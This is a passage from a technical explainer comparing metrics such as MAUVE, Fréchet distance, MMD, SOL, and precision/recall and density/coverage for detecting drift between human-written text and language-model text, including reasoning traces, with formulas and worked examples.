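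To turn these choices into a ranking, the study fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each setting a score $w$ such that

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i-w_j)/100}}$$

This is much like the rating of chess players. Human text scored 47.3 for being human-like, and the eight machine settings scored as follows.

| Model and decoding | Human-likeness score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| XL, nucleus | 15.7 | 0.940 |
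| Large, nucleus | 12.6 | 0.936 |
| XL, plain | 9.0 | 0.882 |
| Medium, nucleus | −3.4 | 0.915 |
| Large, plain | −6.9 | 0.845 |
| Small, nucleus | −15.8 | 0.878 |
| Small, plain | −27.5 | 0.589 |
| Medium, plain | −30.8 | 0.373 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.952, compared with 0.810 for perplexity. MAUVE's correlations are lower for the other two questions, at 0.857 for which text made more sense and 0.810 for which was more interesting. With plain sampling, the medium model unexpectedly scores worse than the small one on both MAUVE and the human ratings.

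With only eight settings, 0.952 means two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The medium model with nucleus sampling should be below XL with plain sampling, and the small model with nucleus sampling should be below the large one with plain sampling. Both mistakes favour nucleus sampling. The study used MAUVE itself to choose how much probability the nucleus should cover for each model, which may have slightly biased the comparison toward nucleus sampling.

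*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* applies a stricter test to the version with the extra half-counts. It moves every score up or down by one standard deviation, using the combination that agrees least with the human ranking, and reports the resulting correlation, which was 0.857 for human-likeness.

Pillutla and colleagues also checked MAUVE without human raters, by training classifiers to tell machine text from human text in news articles and stories and recording how often they succeeded. The easier a setting's text was to detect, the lower its MAUVE tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.956 for news and 0.893 for stories.

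This is decent evidence that MAUVE could rank the text generators of 2021, but much weaker evidence about drift. The raters read at most 256 tokens of each continuation, and no one in the study looked at a reasoning trace. The settings also differed by a whole model size or in decoding method, while successive checkpoints of one model will usually be much more alike. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* warns that subtle differences are much harder to measure, and advises using the scores only to compare models, since the absolute values mean little.

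### Two simpler summaries

The area under the curve is one way to summarize the two errors as a single number. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* defines two others that don't need the exponential or the constant $c$. Both are distances, so a value of zero means the histograms are identical.

The frontier integral averages the two errors over all mixtures, weighting each error by its histogram's share in the mixture:

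$$\mathrm{FI}(P,Q) = 2\int_0^1 \Big(\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)\Big)\,d\lambda$$

The factor of 2 makes its maximum 1. There is no need for a grid of $\lambda$, because the integral has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{FI}(P,Q) = \sum_j \left(\frac{P(j)+Q(j)}{2} - \frac{P(j)\,Q(j)}{P(j)-Q(j)}\ln\frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}\right)$$

A cluster in which the two shares are equal adds nothing to the sum. A cluster that contains only model text adds half of its share, so an entirely new kind of text raises the sum in proportion to how common it is.

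The midpoint summary uses only the even mixture and takes the plain average of the two errors:

$$\mathrm{Mid}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_{1/2}) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_{1/2})$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is much older than MAUVE. In the two-cluster example, the frontier integral is about 0.068 and the midpoint is about 0.051.

Both are less flat than MAUVE when the histograms are close. Halving the shift in the example reduces the frontier integral from 0.068 to 0.015, a factor of between four and five, while MAUVE's distance from 1 falls by a factor of 14. When gibberish in its own cluster increases from 1% to 10%, the frontier integral also grows roughly tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.052. MAUVE's distance from 1 grows about seventyfold over the same range, with nearly all of the growth toward the 10% end. The frontier integral would be easier to read in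 a plot over training.

The choice of summary hardly matters for ranking models, though. On the GPT-2 text, the three summaries put the settings in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. In the stricter comparison with human judgments of human-likeness, the frontier integral did somewhat better than the other two, at 0.929 against 0.857. This is weak evidence for preferring it, because the gain came from a single pair of settings. The frontier integral put XL with plain sampling clearly above the small model with nucleus sampling, as the raters did, while MAUVE and the midpoint scored the two within a standard deviation of each other.

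### Why MAUVE works

If a single point on the curve ranks models as well as the whole area under it does, the curve can't be the main reason for MAUVE's success. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) argue this in detail in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. MAUVE introduced both a new divergence and the replacement of texts by clusters. They argue that its success comes from the clusters, and that the clusters work for a different reason than the one originally given.

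Officially, the histograms are an approximation to the full distributions over texts. Write $p$ and $q$ for those full distributions. The KL divergence between them splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \sum_j P(j)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid j)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid j)\big)$$

The first part compares how often each cluster occurs. The second compares the texts inside each cluster, where $p(\cdot\mid j)$ is the distribution of human texts within cluster $j$. Neither part can be negative, so

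$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The histograms therefore give a lower bound on the divergence, and the missing part can be any size. The same split applies to every divergence on MAUVE's curve, so, ignoring sampling noise, a MAUVE score computed from clusters can overestimate the true score but not underestimate it.

Clustering can hide differences between traces. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ was about 0.37 because the calculation treated full sentences and clipped notes as separate categories. If both kinds of trace fell into one cluster, perhaps because they were about the same problem, the KL divergence between the cluster distributions would be zero and MAUVE would be 1, its maximum.

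A lower bound might still be close in practice, so Pimentel and colleagues tested it. They took the probabilities that four sizes of GPT-2 assign to their own texts and compared them with two estimates made from 5,000 samples. One estimate came from a simple model of five-word sequences, and the other from how often the text's cluster occurred. The word-sequence estimates correlated strongly with the true probabilities. The cluster estimates correlated negatively with them for all four sizes, so texts in common clusters tended to be less probable.

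This seems to seriously undermine the approximation, though text length may explain part of it. The probability of a text falls with every word added, so long texts are almost always less probable than short ones. The same is true of the probabilities from a word-sequence model, but there is no particular reason for a cluster's frequency to fall with text length. Either way, the histograms are clearly not a rough copy of the distribution over texts.

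Pimentel and colleagues then computed five divergences from both the word-sequence models and the clusters, and compared all ten results with the human scores from 2021. Every divergence agreed better with the raters when it used clusters, and its value varied less between random seeds. Among the cluster versions, plain $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, kept finite by adding one text to every count, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area. With eight settings that advantage may be luck, but MAUVE's new divergence clearly wasn't needed.

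*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* argues that the embeddings matter and that clustering is just a convenient way to use them. It tests versions that replace the clusters with nearest neighbours, a classifier, or fitted Gaussians, all computed from the same embeddings. At their best settings, these versions ranked the GPT-2 text almost the same way as the clustering version, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Versions without the learned embeddings did poorly. One based on shared sequences of three word pieces had a worst-case correlation of 0.50 with human judgments of human-likeness, and one computed directly from model probabilities had 0.37.

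The reply is probably right. Pimentel and colleagues never tried embeddings without clusters, so their experiment couldn't separate the effects of embeddings and clustering. The string-based tests used only 800 texts in one case and 200 in the other, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the reply. Both papers also rely on the same eight settings and the same human scores, but they agree that MAUVE's success has little to do with the curve.

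### Differences inside a cluster

MAUVE, the frontier integral and the midpoint are all computed from the same two cluster histograms, which leave out part of the KL divergence. As a result, none of them can detect drift that leaves every text in its old cluster.

Whether drift would change the cluster counts depends on what the clusters reflect. The news clusters seemed to reflect region and subject to some extent. If clusters of reasoning traces did the same, the trace that called a groomer's price "the total cost of the dog" would probably sit among other traces about prices and discounts, next to human solutions that use the words normally. Training could make that odd usage universal and barely change the counts, because only traces near the border of a cluster would be likely to cross into another.

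MAUVE could miss clipped writing in the same way, since Pimentel and colleagues found that deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from human-written text hardly affected the cluster-based scores. They suggest that this insensitivity may even have helped MAUVE. The better text generators already wrote grammatically, so a measure that ignored surface details could better reflect whether the text was coherent. In reasoning traces, however, an overseer would want to detect changes such as missing articles and repeated words, so a property that may have helped to rank GPT-2 models could become a handicap.

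The score can also fall when only the mix of topics differs. If geometry questions make up more of the model's traces than of the human reference, the geometry clusters hold a larger share of the model's text and the score falls, even if the model writes about geometry exactly as people do.

Using more and smaller clusters would miss fewer of the differences within clusters, but each cluster would contain fewer texts and the counts would be noisier. Another option is to compare human and model texts within a single cluster, which estimates the missing term directly. With 10,000 texts in 500 clusters, however, each cluster has an average of ten human and ten model texts, far too few to detect a gradual change in a word's meaning.

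## Fréchet, kernel and transport distances between embeddings

Fréchet, kernel and transport distances use the embeddings directly instead of cluster counts, so a slight shift in every text changes the result even if no text changes cluster. However, each distance fails to detect certain other kinds of change.

### Comparing two Gaussians

To compute the Fréchet distance, you first fit a Gaussian to each set of embeddings. The Gaussian has a mean vector $\mu$, which is the average embedding, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. With $r$ for the human reference and $g$ for generated text, the distance is

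$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The first term measures how far apart the two centres are. The second, in which $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, measures how differently the two sets spread out. (Strictly, this is the square of a distance, but most papers report it in this form.)

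In one dimension, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the embeddings of human texts follow $N(0,1)$ and those of model texts follow $N(0.3,\,1.2^2)$, the result is $0.09+0.04=0.13$.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the same number in terms of optimal transport, as the smallest possible average squared distance that human texts must move to turn the human Gaussian into the model's Gaussian. In the example, the best plan moves a text at $x$ to $0.3+1.2x$, and the average of $(0.3+0.2x)^2$ is again 0.13.

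The covariances matter when two features start to occur together. Suppose sentence length and symbol use each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both collections, but are uncorrelated in human traces and have a correlation of 0.8 in the model's. The Fréchet distance is then 0.42, even though neither feature differs by itself.

Unlike MAUVE, the Fréchet distance also keeps growing as strange text moves further from human writing. For the model that writes gibberish in 1% of its traces, the Fréchet distance is 0.016 if the gibberish lies 5 standard deviations from the human average along one dimension, and 1.55 if it lies 20 standard deviations away. MAUVE would be about 0.999 in both cases.

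The drawback is that the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Suppose that, along one dimension, human texts follow $N(0,1)$, while half of the model's texts lie at −1 and the other half at +1. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. If the dimension measured wordiness, humans would mostly write traces of middling wordiness, and the model would write none. Such an exact match is unlikely in practice, but the distance cannot detect any difference in shape beyond the mean and covariance.

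### From images to text

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure for images as the Fréchet Inception Distance in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They were working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The embeddings came from Inception, an image-recognition network. They used only means and covariances for practical reasons, and chose a Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

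Heusel and colleagues tested the Fréchet distance by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways, including blurring them, covering parts with black rectangles and replacing some with unrelated pictures. The distance rose steadily with the damage in all six tests, while an older measure, the Inception Score, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The replacement test most resembles occasional gibberish among normal traces, but its mildest level replaced a quarter of the photographs. In their one language experiment, they compared the frequencies of short sequences instead, because they believed the Fréchet distance worked only for images.

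Others soon tried it on text anyway. In April 2018, *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* replaced Inception with InferSent, a sentence-embedding model, and used the resulting Fréchet InferSent Distance, among other measures, to compare three families of autoencoders (models that compress a sentence and rebuild it). No family did best on every measure. Two months later, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta et al., 2018) studied the distance alongside word-overlap scores, language-model scores and human ratings.

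*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that Semeniuta and colleagues found the distance insensitive to the choice of embedding model. The study used a different embedding model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and picked its best GANs by the resulting distance. The distance was sensitive to sentence length, so the study compared only GANs whose sentence lengths matched the data. It lists low sensitivity to word order as an advantage over word-overlap scores. This may be an advantage for ranking GANs, but it is a drawback for detecting garbled reasoning.

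Later work used BERT embeddings. Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) used them to measure quality and diversity together, and Xiang and colleagues (2021) used the Fréchet BERT Distance to assess dialogue systems. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that the distance was slow to use in significance tests, which recompute it many times. The matrix square root was slow because the product of two covariance matrices isn't symmetric. The formula above avoids this problem because the matrix inside its square root is symmetric and has a square root with the same trace.

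Pillutla and colleagues scored GPT-2's continuations of web articles at increasing lengths. GPT-2 tends to go off topic as it continues, so longer text should score worse. MAUVE scores got worse with length for every model size, as expected, but longer text scored better on the Fréchet distance.

One possible explanation is that the Fréchet distance depends on the scale of the embeddings. Halving every vector, for instance, divides the distance by four. If the vectors of longer texts lie closer together, the distance shrinks even when the two collections are just as easy to tell apart. Reasoning traces can grow much longer during reinforcement learning, so the Fréchet distance could fall because of their length rather than a return to human-like writing.

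The measure is still used for text. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) includes it alongside MAUVE in a toolkit for checking synthetic court cases and clinical notes.

A single Fréchet score can be hard to interpret, as work on images shows. Running the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 for more steps improves individual images according to ImageReward, a model that rates image quality, but increases the Fréchet distance from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lee and Kim explain this by splitting the transport cost into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space, which add up to the total. Of 2,048 directions, one accounted for 24% of the distance and about two-thirds of the increase. This direction corresponded mainly to simplicity of composition. The extra steps made the images more like clean pictures of a single subject, while COCO is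 full of cluttered scenes.

A similar breakdown for reasoning traces might show whether a rising distance came from clipped grammar or just from a different mix of questions. Lee and Kim's case studies cover images, video and proteins, so it's unclear how easily people could name the directions for text.

### Why small samples look too far apart

Two samples from the same body of human text almost never have exactly the same average embedding. The formula squares the difference between the averages, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and the estimated distance is too high on average.

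The size of this bias is easy to work out for the mean term. Suppose that embeddings have 768 independent dimensions with variance 1, and that both samples contain $N$ texts from the same distribution. In each dimension, the squared difference between the two sample means averages $2/N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_r-\hat\mu_g\|^2 = \frac{2\times 768}{N}$$

With 1,000 texts on each side this is about 1.5, although the true distance is zero.

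The covariance term is much worse because a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from 1,000 texts. For Gaussian embeddings with $d$ dimensions, the term adds approximately $d(d+1)/2N$.

| Texts on each side | Mean term | Covariance term | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 295 | 297 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 148 | 148 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 74 | 74 |

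By comparison, a real shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every dimension would add only 7.7. The bias is usually smaller for real embeddings than in the table, because most of their variance lies in a few directions.

Using the same number of texts for every checkpoint helps but isn't enough, because the bias also depends on how varied the texts are. If training halved the variance of the model's embeddings, the bias in the mean term would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2. A checkpoint could therefore score slightly better just by producing more repetitive text.

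Chong and Forsyth (2020) proposed a remedy for image models in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score*. The bias is roughly proportional to $1/N$, so they compute the distance at several sample sizes, plot it against $1/N$ and fit a straight line. The height of the line at $1/N=0$ estimates the distance for an infinitely large sample. With only two sample sizes, $N$ and $2N$, this amounts to

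$$\mathrm{FD}_\infty \approx 2\,\mathrm{FD}_{2N}-\mathrm{FD}_N$$

For the first two rows of the table, extrapolation gives $2\times148.4-296.8=0$, the correct value. But it also magnifies random noise, and the bias may not follow a straight line when there are fewer texts than dimensions. If only the number of model texts varies and the human corpus stays fixed, the result still includes sampling error from the human corpus.

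Another option is to reduce the number of embedding dimensions before computing the distance. With 20 dimensions instead of 768, the total bias at 1,000 texts would be about 0.25. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* found that its Gaussian version needed an extreme reduction of this kind to work. However, the distance no longer measures any drift in the discarded dimensions.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

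Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, doesn't require fitting a distribution at all. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings, and compares average similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two random human texts, and $y$ and $y'$ are two random model texts. If both collections follow the same distribution, a human text is on average as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the three terms cancel. If the distributions differ, pairs from the same collection are on average more alike than mixed pairs.

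The unbiased estimate from $m$ human and $n$ model texts is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The condition $i\neq j$ excludes comparisons of a text with itself. A text is always perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would overstate how similar the texts in each collection are to each other. Without them, the estimate averages exactly zero for identical distributions at any sample size, and individual estimates are often slightly negative.

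With the dot product, the simplest kernel, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the squared distance between the two means, which is the first term of the Fréchet distance. In the example with 768 dimensions, the ordinary estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ averages 1.5 and the unbiased one averages zero. Pillutla and colleagues describe the Kernel Inception Distance, an MMD for image embeddings, as the unbiased counterpart of the Fréchet distance.

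The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.021 for the shifted Gaussian from the earlier example and 0.044 for the model with half its texts at −1 and half at +1, for which the Fréchet distance was zero. But the Kernel Inception Distance normally uses a cubic kernel, which compares only the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. All three match in the half-and-half example, so the cubic kernel also gives zero.

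A Gaussian kernel also requires choosing a width. If the width is too small, almost no texts count as similar, and if it's too large, they all do.

Even an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ can miss rare events. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's traces is gibberish and the rest follows the same distribution as human text, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. With the Gaussian kernel above and gibberish far from all human text, 1% gibberish gives an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of about 0.0001. With 1,000 texts on each side, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.0008, so this difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. At 10% gibberish, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 0.012 and would be easy to detect.

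### SOL: comparing every token

Transport cost is also defined for distributions that aren't Gaussian. For two equal-sized samples of single numbers, an optimal plan is to sort both samples and pair the numbers in order, starting with the smallest. The squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared gap between paired numbers. It is 0.40 for the half-and-half example and 0.13 for the shifted Gaussian.

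Finding the best pairing of long vectors takes a lot of computation. Sliced Wasserstein distances reduce this by projecting the vectors onto many random directions, solving the easy one-dimensional pairing problem for each, and averaging the results.

Dropping the Gaussian assumption isn't enough to make a good measure of text, since *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* found that some transport distances failed to follow expected trends. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, change how they represent the text as well. MAUVE and the Fréchet distance normally use one vector per text, but SOL, short for sliced optimal transport for language, keeps the vector that a language model computes at every token. It works as follows:

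1. A fixed language model reads each text and produces one vector per token.
2. SOL projects all the token vectors onto a random direction, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and sorts each list.
3. It takes a weighted average of each sorted list, using a random smooth set of weights that can be negative. Each text is now a single number.
4. It sorts these numbers within each collection, pairs them off and averages the squared gaps.
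5. It repeats this for every combination of, by default, 1,024 directions and 1,024 sets of weights.

If $z^P_{(i)}$ and $z^Q_{(i)}$ are the sorted numbers from step 4 for the two collections, with $n$ texts in each, then

$$\mathrm{SOL}^2 = d\cdot\underset{\text{directions, weights}}{\text{average}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z^P_{(i)}-z^Q_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $d$ is the length of a token vector.

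The weights in step 3 let SOL distinguish texts with the same average. Suppose one text's tokens project to 1, 1, 1, 1 and another's to 0, 0, 2, 2. With equal weights, both texts become 1. With weights of −1 for the lower half and +1 for the upper half, the first becomes 0 and the second becomes 1. This could help with a trace that is mostly normal but has a short unreadable stretch, because a few unusual tokens may hardly move the average.

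Kornhardt and colleagues prove that the exact distance between two collections is zero only if they contain the same texts, provided the language model never gives two different texts the same final vector. The Fréchet distance does not have this guarantee.

#### Agreement with human readers

The human test used ratings that Pillutla and colleagues had collected for eight GPT-2 settings. The original set of texts seemed incomplete, so Kornhardt and colleagues generated new ones. They also dropped ratings that took 25 seconds or less, which left 1,698 of 3,240. The table gives worst-case rank correlations for texts of up to 256 tokens, the maximum length the raters saw. Dream-7B is a newer model whose vector for each token depends on the text before and after it.

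| | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream-7B | SOL, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |
| Interesting | 0.643 | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.857 |
| Made sense | 0.833 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

SOL leads throughout the table, but with a third embedding model, OLMo2 1B, MAUVE did slightly better on ratings of which text was more interesting. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens, SOL's lead on human-likeness with GPT-2 Large shrank to 0.881 against 0.857, the difference made by swapping one pair of neighbouring settings in the ranking. The ratings also come from the same small study that supports MAUVE, so they are only modest evidence that SOL is better.

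SOL passes the test that the Fréchet distance failed, because its value rose as GPT-2's texts got longer. It also put GPT-2 XL's decoding methods in the expected order for continuations of web articles, with 0.27 for nucleus sampling, 0.51 for plain sampling and 3.78 for greedy decoding.

#### Damaged text and lost variety

Kornhardt and colleagues also damaged web text by shuffling words or inserting a meaningless marker. SOL rose steadily with the amount of damage for all four language models they tried. Shuffling 1% of the words raised the squared distance computed with GPT-2 Large by 46% compared with undamaged text, but lowered MAUVE only from 0.9702 to 0.9701.

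Much of this sensitivity doesn't come from the special weights. A simpler version that averages each text's token vectors and then applies sliced Wasserstein distance also responded strongly. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.8 times its value for clean text and the simpler version to 10.7 times its own. Reordering sentences raised them to 2.6 and 2.1 times. Duplicating and deleting passages raised the simpler version slightly more, to 8.8 times against 8.6 for SOL, so SOL offers no clear advantage for detecting repetition.

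Another experiment simulated mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs, by gradually replacing 3,000 web texts with copies of a single one. The average variety of tokens within each text stayed the same, and perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 14.1 to 8.9, which people usually read as an improvement. SOL rose sharply, which shows an advantage over scores computed one text at a time. The experiment didn't include MAUVE, whose score should also change, falling as the copies pile up in one cluster.

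In a milder version, the reference was an even mix of world news and sports. SOL rose steadily both when the researchers removed sports articles and when they added articles on business and technology. Like MAUVE, SOL therefore responds to changes in the mix of topics as well as in the writing.

#### Where in the text the change occurs

For reasoning traces, a more serious weakness is that SOL's sensitivity can depend on where the damage is. GPT-2 and most similar models compute each token's vector from the text before it. An odd word near the start therefore affects nearly all the vectors, while one near the end affects only a few. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens within either the first or the last 5% of each text:

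| Language model | Undamaged | Start damaged | End damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.224 | 0.340 | 0.226 |
| OLMo2 1B | 0.870 | 2.048 | 0.913 |
| Dream-7B | 2.493 | 4.496 | 4.621 |

With GPT-2 Large, damage at the end was almost undetectable. DeepSeek V3.2's traces get more clipped as they go on, so this insensitivity could easily hide the drift that matters. Dream-7B is about equally sensitive to damage at both ends, and Kornhardt and colleagues recommend it partly for that reason. It is slower, taking 376 seconds to process 5,000 texts on one consumer graphics card, compared with 71 for GPT-2 Large. The default distance calculation then takes about a second, or 19 seconds with the larger number of directions and weights recommended for Dream-7B.

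The first column also shows that SOL is positive for two samples of ordinary human text. The exact distance would be zero, but sampling differences raise the estimate, as they do for the Fréchet distance. SOL's scale also depends on the language model, so only values from the same model are comparable.

Kornhardt and colleagues suggest that quick SOL estimates from small samples are suitable for monitoring models during training, partly because they found SOL more stable than MAUVE as the sample size changed. Their experiments compare finished models and deliberately damaged text, using only ordinary prose of at most about 1,000 tokens.

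## Precision and recall for text

A model that has narrowed to a few kinds of human text can be the same distance from human writing as one that has started to write things no human would. Suppose human embeddings follow $N(0,1)$ along one dimension, and a model's embeddings are also centered at 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's embeddings stay near the middle of the human range, while with 1.5 they often fall outside it. Both models have a Fréchet distance of 0.25 from human text. MAUVE has the same limitation because it is symmetric.

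Precision and recall measure the two problems separately. Precision is the share of model text that falls where human text lies, and recall is the share of human text that falls where model text lies. The narrow model has high precision and low recall, and the wide one has the reverse. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) give a real example in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, with two image models trained on handwritten digits. The models had similar Fréchet distances, 32 and 29, but one drew realistic versions of only some digits, and the other drew poor versions of all ten.

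### Drawing balls around texts

To compute either number, you need a rule for where a collection "lies". The usual rule comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, who designed it for images. For text it works like this:

1. Embed equal numbers of human and model texts.
2. Around each human embedding, draw a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest human neighbour.
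3. Count the model embeddings that fall inside at least one ball. Their share is the precision.
4. Draw balls around the model embeddings in the same way, and count the human embeddings inside at least one of them. Their share is the recall.

Balls are small where texts are close together and large where texts are sparse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k=3$ and 50,000 images from each distribution. A larger $k$ makes every ball bigger, which raises both precision and recall, so scores from studies with different settings aren't comparable.

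In a one-dimensional example with $k=1$, five human texts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so together their balls cover −1 to 5. The model's texts lie at 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 8 and 9. The first three are inside that range and the last two are outside, so precision is 0.6. The balls around the model's first three texts are small and contain only the human text at 2. The other two balls contain no human texts, so recall is 0.2. The model's text has narrowed, which lowers recall, and some of it is unlike the human texts, which lowers precision.

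Adding one human outlier at 12 raises precision from 0.6 to 1, although the model hasn't changed. The outlier's nearest human neighbour is at 4, so its ball has a radius of 8 and stretches from 4 to 20, which covers the model's strange texts at 8 and 9.

An outlier among the model's texts inflates recall instead. If we remove the human outlier and the model writes one piece of gibberish at −10, the ball around that text reaches to 1.7 and covers the human texts at 0 and 1, so recall rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A model that has just begun to write gibberish could therefore appear to cover more of human writing than before.

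### The earlier curve

Sajjadi and colleagues had defined precision and recall a year earlier by comparing histograms. They cluster the pooled embeddings, much as MAUVE does but with only 20 clusters, and look for a distribution $\mu$ that the human histogram $P$ and the model histogram $Q$ have in common:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\nu_P$ is what the model misses and $\nu_Q$ is what it wrongly adds. The model then has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$, so the result is a curve.

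In the earlier case, humans write 90% full sentences and 10% clipped notes, while a model writes half of each. If $\mu$ is the model's own distribution, precision is 1, but recall is only 0.2 because half of $\mu$ is clipped notes and only 10% of human text is. If $\mu$ is the human distribution, recall is 1 and precision is 0.56. One choice of $\mu$ between these two gives 0.6 for both.

The highest precision and the highest recall on this curve are both 1, because humans and the model each write both kinds of trace. The nearest-neighbour version estimates only these two values, so in principle it does not detect that the model writes five times too many notes.

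Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, connected this curve with the kind that MAUVE uses. They place a third distribution $R$ between $P$ and $Q$ and measure its divergence from each, using the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence as the member of order 1. At infinite order the divergence depends only on the largest ratio:

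$$D_\infty(R\,\|\,P) = \ln \max_x \frac{R(x)}{P(x)}$$

Then $e^{-D_\infty(R\|P)}$ is the largest share of $P$ that $R$ could make up, which is the recall $\beta$ with $R$ in the role of $\mu$. Djolonga and colleagues proved the equivalence for histograms, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extended it to general distributions. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) brings most of the later variants, including the nearest-neighbour one, into a single framework that gives whole curves.

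The clustered version misjudged image quality when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested it on four settings of a model that generates faces. One setting produced excellent but very similar faces and received the lowest precision of the four. Another produced faces that were nearly all visibly broken, yet it received an almost perfect score. They suspect that very similar images end up in clusters with no real photographs, so good images count as unrealistic. A reasoning model that settles into a single style might cause the same error.

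### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that the nearest-neighbour version also gives scores that are too low when the two distributions are identical. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, when both should be close to 1. The paper proposed two replacement metrics.

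Density replaces precision. It counts how many human balls each model text falls in, where precision asks only whether there is at least one:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{\text{human balls that contain model text } j\}$$

with $M$ the number of model texts. If the distributions are identical, density averages exactly 1. A model text that lies only in an outlier's ball adds just $1/k$ to the count, so the protection depends on $k$. With $k=5$ the outlier's effect would be a fifth as large as on precision, but with $k=1$, as on the line, there is no protection at all.

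Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of human texts whose ball contains at least one model text. Because all the balls are now centered on human texts, gibberish from the model can't create a huge one. If the distributions are identical and the samples are large, coverage averages about $1-1/2^k$, or 0.97 for $k=5$.

| Example on the line | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
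| Original texts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Human outlier added at 12 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Model gibberish added at −10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the first row, density is above 1, its value for a perfect match, even though two of the model's five texts are strange. The other three texts sit where human texts are most crowded, and each falls in two balls, which more than offsets the strange ones. So if training narrows a model, density could rise even if the model also starts to write occasional nonsense.

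Coverage has a clearer advantage over recall. Naeem and colleagues simulated a model that starts with ten kinds of output in equal amounts and gradually shifts toward one of them. Recall did not reflect the change until the favoured kind made up 90% of the output, while coverage fell steadily. They also added distorted images to the output of a face generator, which raised recall by more than 11% and coverage by less than 2%.

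### Language models and instruction tuning

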